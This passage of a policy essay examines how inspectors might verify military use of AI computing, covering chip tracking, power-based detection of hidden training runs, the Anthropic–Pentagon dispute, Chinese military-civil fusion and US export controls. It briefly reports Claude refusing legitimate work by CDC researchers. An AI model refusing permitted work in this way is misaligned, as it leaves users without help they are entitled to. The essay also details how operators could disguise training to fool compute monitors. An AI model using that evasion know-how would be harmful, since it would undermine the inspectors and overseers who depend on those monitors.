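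Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 1% of a fleet is missing, 300 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Nobody uses this method for export control yet.

A cheaper method estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message from a server and the chip's reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara and colleagues, 2025) explains that several servers in known places can narrow down the region. Each chip has a built-in cryptographic identity, which makes it hard for another device to answer on its behalf. Engineers have built a rudimentary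 version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

An owner can still cheat by delaying replies, by using unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is, or by taking over one of the servers. The method also gives no information about a chip that someone diverts before switching it on. When it works, an inspector learns the number and location of the known chips, but not what they compute.

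### Finding undeclared data centres

A site on the scale of Abilene is hard to hide from satellites, but smaller ones are not. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that a data centre drawing about 1 megawatt has no distinctive outside signature, because it can use ordinary air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. Electricity records help a little, because data centres draw a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night.

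At Abilene's rate of about 2 kilowatts per chip, a 1-megawatt building could run 500 chips, so hiding 100,000 chips would take 200 such buildings. Training one model across 200 sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, although Baker and colleagues say that developers are getting better at it. Running many copies of a finished model across those sites is easier because the copies don't need to communicate with each other.

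*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only under demanding conditions. Few companies can make the pressure vessels, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. According to the paper, ordinary industrial buildings are an easier disguise, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff attract no attention.

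If a state does declare its data centres, checking that nobody adds or removes chips looks feasible soon. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think inspectors could jointly monitor the gates within two years, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories.

### Telling training from running

Chips use power differently when they train a model than when they run one, because only training updates the weights. The speed of the update depends mostly on how fast the chip can move numbers in and out of memory, which gives the chip's power draw a recognisable pattern during training.

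Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work in five-second samples. Their software distinguished training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways to disguise training as running a model, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise mixed very light training with ordinary use, and a detector that had not been trained on it caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the training update raised that to at least 98%.

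Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect hidden training from readings that chips already report about themselves. The method needs no extra equipment and was about 98% accurate, but the most effective disguise cut detection to 43%. The operator also controls the software that reports the readings and could substitute old ones. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem but requires physical access to the chips.

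Another approach is to record what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this on one H200 GPU and detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. However, an operator can defeat the check by secretly running training while the inspector records the permitted work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training (90 seconds in total) to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold hid one kind of secret training completely, and the inspector would have had no warning that the monitor had failed.

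The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could reduce the false alarms by looking for alarms that occur on many chips at once, since a large training run uses many chips together. But Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model.

A single power meter for a whole site would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting the rhythm in power use that arises when thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, during large training runs. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the method still caught at least 87% of such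 runs within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result. All the power data came from a simulation, so the method's performance at a real site is still unknown, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false detections.

None of these methods does much to detect military use. Detecting a training run does not show that its purpose is military, since the model may be for a bank. Military use may also involve no training run to detect, as the previous section's hacking examples needed no further training. A monitor that correctly identified a workload as running a model would give the same result for 100,000 AI agents doing customer service as for 100,000 doing hacking.

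### Checking a declared training run

Inspectors could learn more from the records of a training run. The developer would keep its data, its code and copies of the weights at regular points in training. Inspectors would pick stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a separate cluster that both sides secured, and check that the results matched. If a tenth of the stretches were false, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Power sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing on the site.

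Inspection could reveal the size of a training run, its data and its method. It could sometimes reveal the purpose too, since a model trained on sonar recordings, for example, is probably related to submarines. Baker and colleagues list limits on weapons data as a possible arms control rule, but warn that small models often suffice for narrow military tasks. By the earlier figures, lightly adapting a commercial model would take two weeks on 1,000 chips, which would also fall below their definition of large-scale use.

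Devices could collect some of the same information automatically. Security features in the chips could log which programs ran, or separate devices could copy the traffic between chips. The logs would be useful only if inspectors trusted the chip's manufacturer, and China might not trust Nvidia. The most thorough traffic monitors would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, and inspectors could learn nothing from encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the keys. Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could eventually have several independent ways to check large-scale AI, but that evaders could probably get round the technical ones until much more research was done.

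### A bank and an air force

The same model can do the same kind of work for a bank and for an air force, so an inspector may be able to verify how much computing a site does without learning whom it serves. Nuclear inspectors look for a physical property that separates permitted from forbidden uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 missile treaty. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, and only one was banned, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell them apart with a detector and learn little else. AI has no comparable measurement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that tests can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one.

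Inspectors would often learn more from a customer list than from any sensor. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer, and comparing what customers say they do with their actual business. They rate the effectiveness of the audits as medium, though untried, and that of the comparison as low. Front companies could defeat either check. The proposals are also meant for American officials checking foreign buyers, and Amazon seems much less likely to show a Chinese inspector its list of American government customers.

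Employees may also know what the compute is used for. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest protected whistleblower channels and staff interviews, neither of which needs new technology. Nobody knows how reliable these methods would be, and a small, vetted team could do the military work. Automation may also leave fewer employees to interview.

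| Method | What it could show | Could it show purpose? | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracking chips** | Location and number of known chips | No | Location checks exist as prototypes |
| **Satellites and power records** | Large sites | Rarely | Works for the biggest sites, fails at about 1 megawatt |
| **Power sensors** | Training or running | No | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
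| **Repeating parts of a training run** | Size, data and method | Sometimes, from the data | Mostly unbuilt |
| **Customer audits** | Who rents the computing | Often, if the records are honest | New |
| **Staff and whistleblowers** | Whatever staff know | Yes, if they talk | Available, with uncertain reliability |

The inspection methods that come closest to revealing purpose also give inspectors the most access to secrets. An inspector who reads a developer's training data and code learns how to copy its model. Reading customers' questions may expose medical records or intelligence reports. Even a power probe is risky. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used similar measurements to recover a model's design and weights. Vaynman and Volpe's warning about widely used technology applies strongly to a data centre that serves both banks and armed forces, because an inspector who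 could confirm the civilian work would also learn what the armed forces were doing there and which site to attack.

Baker and colleagues propose a partial solution, an automated test that would run on the jointly secured cluster and report only whether the developer had complied. A yes-or-no answer is too small to contain a model's weights. But the test needs a rule that a program can apply, and "not for military use" is not such a rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices might block particular kinds of dangerous biological data, or lock a chip that was controlling a military drone, but it calls the second idea more speculative. Neither measure would detect an officer using an ordinary chatbot to plan a campaign.

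The secrecy is also harder to maintain when a test gives an unclear answer. Baker and colleagues propose first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and eventually perhaps letting inspectors read the code themselves or demanding that the site shut down. A developer would therefore risk exposing its secrets whenever a rival was suspicious, and false alarms would increase that risk.

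### Would limits on quantity or sites be enough?

If purpose is hard to check, states could instead cap the number of chips a country owns. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying such a cap requires only a search for undeclared chips, not inspection of how chips are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would put large clusters under constant monitoring and require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

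The 2015 agreement with Iran shows why a limit on quantity can work. Iran kept about 5,000 old centrifuges running, each doing roughly 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, for a total of about 4,500 SWU a year. Making 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,900 SWU, or some 13 months at that rate, and somewhat less if Iran used its permitted stock of enriched uranium. Inspectors could count the centrifuges, and everyone could calculate how long Iran would need to make that amount.

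Doing the same for AI is harder because the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling. Under a cap of 10,000 chips, training the model in the earlier example from scratch would take four years at first, but only about five months two years later if the computing needed falls by two-thirds a year. The cap would have to keep shrinking to preserve the same delay. It would also do little to prevent conversion, since the same chips could adapt an existing model in about two weeks. The cap's greatest military benefit is probably that it would limit how many copies of a model a government could run.

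Iran could accept its enrichment limit partly because it bought fuel for its power reactor from Russia. The limit of 4,500 SWU a year was about 3% of what a large reactor needs. In a country that makes its own reactor fuel, a cap would either stop the civilian business or leave enough capacity for many bombs. At the commercial plants in Germany and the Netherlands, inspectors rely on checking how far operators enrich uranium. Commercial AI is more like those plants than Iran's, but it has no equivalent of the enrichment level to check. A cap that reassured China would require American companies to switch off most of a very profitable industry.

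Limits on particular sites have a mixed record. Iran's promise to stop enriching uranium at Fordow was easy to check once the site was known, but Iran had built it in secret. For AI, restricting the largest training runs to a few inspected data centres would address fears of a superintelligence project. It suits the case Katzke and Futerman describe, in which such a project is separate from the ordinary economy. It would do much less to limit the use of existing models for hacking, planning or intelligence work.

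*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states may often be satisfied without checks on civilian computing if their intelligence agencies can find the important military facilities. That is plausible for drone factories and missile ranges. For cyber operations, this approach would not give timely warning, because a government can switch from the commercial model to the unrestricted one within hours or days. Even if inspectors had access to every data centre, a rival could have less time to respond than Iran's neighbours had in June 2025.

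## Observed use of commercial AI by the American and Chinese militaries

Inspectors may never be able to tell a bank's computing from an air force's, but armed forces also sign contracts, publish tenders and research papers, and sometimes have to explain their actions in court. These records show that the American and Chinese militaries both already use commercial AI, and they give some idea of how long each took to start.

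### The Pentagon's cloud and its targeting software

In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total by 2028. The orders cover computing and storage for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and portable equipment for units in the field. The Pentagon had been trying to buy a commercial cloud of this kind since 2017. It first chose Microsoft as the only supplier, then cancelled that contract in 2021 after Amazon challenged it in court.

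It is unclear how much of this work runs in the same buildings as ordinary customers' work. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, the military networks run on the same commercial power supplies and servers as industry, and the boundary between civilian computing and military command "has effectively vanished". Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*, an opinion article, notes that Amazon's top-secret cloud appears to be physically separate from its commercial data centres. Both could be right, since top-secret work can have its own buildings while sharing electricity and chip supply with commercial work, and unclassified work can run in shared buildings. In his Modern War Institute article, Dotterrer expects many military uses of AI to run in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

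The best-known military system that uses commercial AI is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-footage project that Google left in 2018. The current system combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map. It marks possible targets, suggests which weapons could reach them, and sends these proposals to officers for approval. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract for it worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison probably overstates the software's effect, because the corps used Maven in exercises and the earlier figure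 comes from a war.

The US military's Maven system uses specialised models to find objects in images. The military later adopted language models to read reports and answer officers' questions. In November 2024 Palantir and Amazon began offering Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Journalists citing unnamed sources have since reported that Claude runs inside Maven.

### Venezuela and Iran

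Officials have confirmed less than journalists have reported. The American military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran war and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to an April 2026 court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

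Claims about Claude in particular operations have weaker support. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude when they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The claim rests on unnamed sources, but a Pentagon memo gives it some indirect support. In the memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in warfighting systems during active operations. The complaint makes sense only if the forces were using Claude in an operation or were about to.

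Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with the company had collapsed. It is a weak source because it only repeats the claim, but the dates make the claim plausible. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. According to Ma's *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (2026), Palantir's AI platforms helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the opening days, though nobody outside the armed forces can say how many they would have struck without the software.

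Truthdig also cites unnamed experts who think Maven probably misidentified a girls' school in Minab as a military target on the first day of the war. The attack killed at least 168 people. Out-of-date intelligence or a human analyst could have caused the same mistake, so the case is not yet good evidence about the software.

### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced the most detailed public evidence of how a commercial model reaches a military. Much of it is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the facts both sides agree on.

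Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

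In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who decides how the military may use Claude.

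On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other by treating Claude as both a security risk and essential to the military.

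Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, and on 5 March the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

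Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, denied the company a fair process, and misused a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

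An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not need to find hostile intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

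Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later resolved the problem. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice.

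On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The second designation stands in the meantime. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

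### Whether a refusal can keep a model civilian

Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude but accepted a wide range of others, including hacking, which needs the least conversion from civilian use. Michael complained in November that the company's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two that Lin found the company had insisted on.

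Anthropic had little power to enforce even those two bans. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but the software cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's requests. Once the company has delivered a model, its bans depend on the customer keeping its promises. Refusals that a developer trains into the model are harder to ignore because they come with the weights, as the Centers for Disease Control found. But the court's account of Claude Gov suggests that developers remove many of these refusals when a government asks.

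Refusal also works badly when other companies can supply a similar product. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down. Anthropic may have kept its later models out of weapons work, but the United States still had access to the capability.

The refusal also did not keep Anthropic's strongest hacking model, Mythos, from the government. In April, while fighting the designation, the company offered Mythos to government partners for cyber defence. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter for the whole government.

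The case shows that an owner can make conversion slower and more expensive. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and a court struck down its broadest punishment. In a podcast quoted by Ma, Michael said he was alarmed that the software might refuse a request during the next war. The dispute was also expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon contract, because its civilian customers include companies that also sell to the government.

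This could reassure a rival somewhat, since an American president evidently cannot count on every developer's help. But the rival would probably pay more attention to the threat of compulsion, which came in peacetime and over uses that the Pentagon said it did not want. Jervis and Mearsheimer both argued that a state cannot rely on another's present intentions. The appeals court let the Pentagon apply much the same reasoning to its own supplier, Anthropic, by judging the company on what it might be able to do, regardless of what it intended.

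### Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of using civilian industry, universities and infrastructure for military as well as economic purposes, and of transferring military technology to business. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of a new commission to run it in 2017. Dotterrer cites Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who sees the policy as a way to reduce friction. Commercial techniques enter military use through procurement, then spread through further contracts and experiments with doctrine.

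A 2025 study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University used procurement notices to examine 2,857 AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes were still the biggest winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were firms or universities outside the traditional defence industry. The PLA does not publish its most secret purchases, so the study probably misses some of the most important ones.

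Research papers show how easily officers can adapt a model that a foreign company has published. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They took a version of Llama 2, whose weights the American company Meta had released, and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce them.

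Such work takes little computing. The model had 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment. If each record had 500 words or fragments and the researchers went through the data three times, the job would take about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could finish it in about eight hours, which is too little computing for any proposed inspection scheme to detect.

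Chinese companies now publish strong models of their own. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and in February the state arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. By that autumn Reuters had found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours, but the speed doesn't show whether the assessments were good. Tenders and papers show what officers want and what researchers have tried, but seldom what units use.

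Several analysts think China's military-civil fusion is less effective than its reputation suggests. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in 2021 that American officials often treated the plan as if it had already succeeded. Private firms faced secrecy requirements, entrenched state competitors and slow procurement, and the party promoted the policy so heavily partly because the civilian and military sectors were so poorly connected. In 2024 Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and commanders who might not trust the systems. These experts have a reason to stress problems, since they are often asking for money, but American officers make similar complaints.

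The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that China plans, under a 2024 programme, to build over 300 data centres that explicitly combine commercial and defence functions. Kania and Laskai's warning applies here, since a plan for a site to serve the army is weak evidence that it does so. A Chinese reader could also point out that the same institute's description of the American military cloud is almost as alarming.

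The clearest difference between the two countries is what a company can do if it objects to military use of its models. Anthropic argued publicly with the US government, sued it, won one case and listed its shares while the other case continued. Chinese developers have nothing like that freedom. They also need to object less often, because anyone, including the PLA, can use the models they have published.

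### How long it took

| Step | Time | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon buys a shared commercial cloud** | 5 years (2017–22) | Procurement and lawsuits |
| **Anthropic gets top-secret clearance** | 18 months | Vetting |
| **Pentagon removes Claude** | 180 days allowed | Replacing it in other systems |
| **Llama 2 becomes ChatBIT** | 11 months to publication | Research and data |
| **DeepSeek R1 appears in a Norinco vehicle** | About a month | Enough work for a display, not for service |
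| **Pentagon's target for each new model** | 30 days | Integration and approval |

By the estimates in the section on conversion, adapting a frontier model might take a day and a half of computing on 100,000 chips. Anthropic's clearance took several hundred times as long. Contracts were also a serious obstacle. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, but that its contract law and procurement rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

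Most of these delays happen only once, since a company keeps its clearance and its connections to military systems. Some work recurs because Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test each new model before anyone can use it in operations. This testing has to fit within the thirty-day target.

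The American and Chinese militaries both lacked usable data, people who could apply AI models, and ways to test them, though neither seems to have been short of the models themselves. The US Army created a formal career track for AI officers only in December 2025. The Pentagon also lacked control over its suppliers.

### A small share of a large industry

Armed forces appear to use very little of the world's commercial AI. Truthdig notes that outsiders know little about the mix of military and civilian work in large data centres, but the American cloud contract allows a rough estimate. The contract's $9 billion, spread evenly over five and a half years, is about $1.6 billion a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that 100 megawatts of current chips earn nearly $200 million a month, so the money would rent about 70 megawatts. The world's AI chips need more than 10,000 megawatts,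 so the contract would account for about 0.7% of that total.

The true figure for that contract is probably lower, since much of the money buys storage and ordinary software, and the Pentagon need not spend it all. But the estimate leaves out the intelligence agencies' cloud contract, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, and the models that the Pentagon buys through firms such as Palantir. Even a total several times larger would be a few per cent.

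This is a good argument against treating every data centre as a military base, but it is weaker evidence that the military could do little. Seventy megawatts would run about 34,000 chips, enough to adapt the frontier model in the earlier example in around four days. Similarly, a reactor operator would need to divert only about 2.5% of a year's fuel to make a bomb. In a long war, a government could draw on the remaining 99% of commercial computing, and this reserve makes the capability latent.

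### What a known customer tells a rival

Foreign governments can tell from public contracts that Amazon and Google work for the American armed forces, but not which of the companies' data centres do the work, how much they do, or whether it involves planning attacks or running payroll. All of a company's data centres therefore come under suspicion, and Iran has used companies' military links to justify attacking some of them.

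The contracts also make restraint harder to show. The states Fuhrmann counts as restrained had each stopped short of some recognisable step towards a bomb. The United States has taken the equivalent steps in intelligence analysis and planning, and its military says it used AI tools in a war. A ban on autonomous killing was one of the few recognisable limits left, and the Pentagon refused to accept one in a contract, though it said it had no intention of using AI that way. It argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should set such limits, but a rival would give more weight to the refusal than to the reason for it.

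China has also given up ambiguity, but did so by announcing military-civil fusion as a national policy before achieving much of it. Party documents have used the phrase less in recent years, though the aim remains. Foreign governments cannot easily check how well the policy works, so a cautious one will plan as if it works the way Xi describes in his speeches, despite his officers' complaints.

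## Government policy in peacetime: export controls and AI hedging

Since October 2022, when it stopped companies from selling China the best AI chips, the American government has planned as if China's military-civil fusion works. Governments rarely publish their assessments of rivals, so these rules are evidence of how officials see China. Officials who give up billions of dollars in exports probably believe at least some of the reasons they give. The evidence is imperfect because the same officials also want American companies to make money and want something to trade in negotiations.

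### The military case for controlling chips

The first of the chip rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It also listed other uses, including radar, jamming, the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It had earlier blacklisted four Chinese organisations over supercomputers that it believed were being used in work on nuclear explosives.

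These are claims about actual use, and the bureau justified acting at once by citing China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use chips this way. It did not argue that capability alone was enough. But the controls covered far more than the uses it listed. Exporters needed a licence to sell a chip above a certain performance to anyone in China, whether a hospital or an arms company, and officials would deny applications by default.

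The bureau explained that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods were meant for military use. Americans therefore needed a licence to help China make the most advanced chips even when they could not find out what the chips were for. The rule was a legal response to Vaynman and Volpe's problem of distinguishability. Because the bureau applied its conclusion about the Chinese state's intentions to every Chinese buyer, a buyer's own honest intentions made almost no difference. But if a chip factory in China had an owner from the United States or a close ally, officials considered each equipment request on its merits, although the factory was under the same Chinese laws as Chinese-owned ones.

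Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That aim concerns military potential, since a lead matters even if a rival's army is not yet using the technology.

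There is some evidence of military use. In January 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military bodies had bought small batches of the banned Nvidia chips. Small batches could be enough to do research or adapt existing models, but not to train a frontier model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNN in 2025 that China's armed forces would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. His argument is reasonable for weapons that have to stay in service for decades, but weaker for a laboratory that needs a few hundred chips this year.

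### From military use to AI itself

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which again gave the aim as limiting China's military modernisation. The bureau described the chips in a press release as "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to more goods made outside the United States and to the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, told its clients that the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. By then Washington wanted to prevent advanced Chinese AI, whether its users were military or civilian.

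In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing worldwide. About 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while some 120 other countries, including Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced quantity limits. The rule also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which would have covered the example model used earlier to estimate conversion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving it to buyers that accepted security conditions. Buyers of nuclear fuel and reactors make a similar bargain when they accept nuclear safeguards.

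The United States limited exports to friendly countries such as Switzerland because chips or model weights might pass through them to someone else, not because it feared an attack from them. These limits also show how widely a policy aimed at potential military capability can apply, since any country with enough chips becomes a possible source of that capability.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal included the control on model weights, which take less work to adapt for hacking than any other asset.

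### Why Washington allowed some sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales, which does not make the chip less useful to an army.

The H200 was a bigger concession. It does about three times as many calculations a second as the A100, which the 2022 rule had banned. In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) forbid military uses and require that buyers screen remote users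 and that an independent laboratory test each shipment. Sales to China must not exceed half of American sales of the same product.

Some of these conditions protect American customers who want the same chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that the chips also incur a 25% tariff when they are imported to the United States on the way to China. The article quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* say he pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

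The ban on military use relies on a distinction that the bureau said in 2022 was hard to make, and it has not become much easier since. The administration may have decided that older chips were safe to sell as long as America stayed ahead. It never agreed to sell Blackwell, the next generation, which fits that explanation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell in two or three years. That would make the Blackwell ban a delay, which is consistent with a policy meant to preserve a lead.

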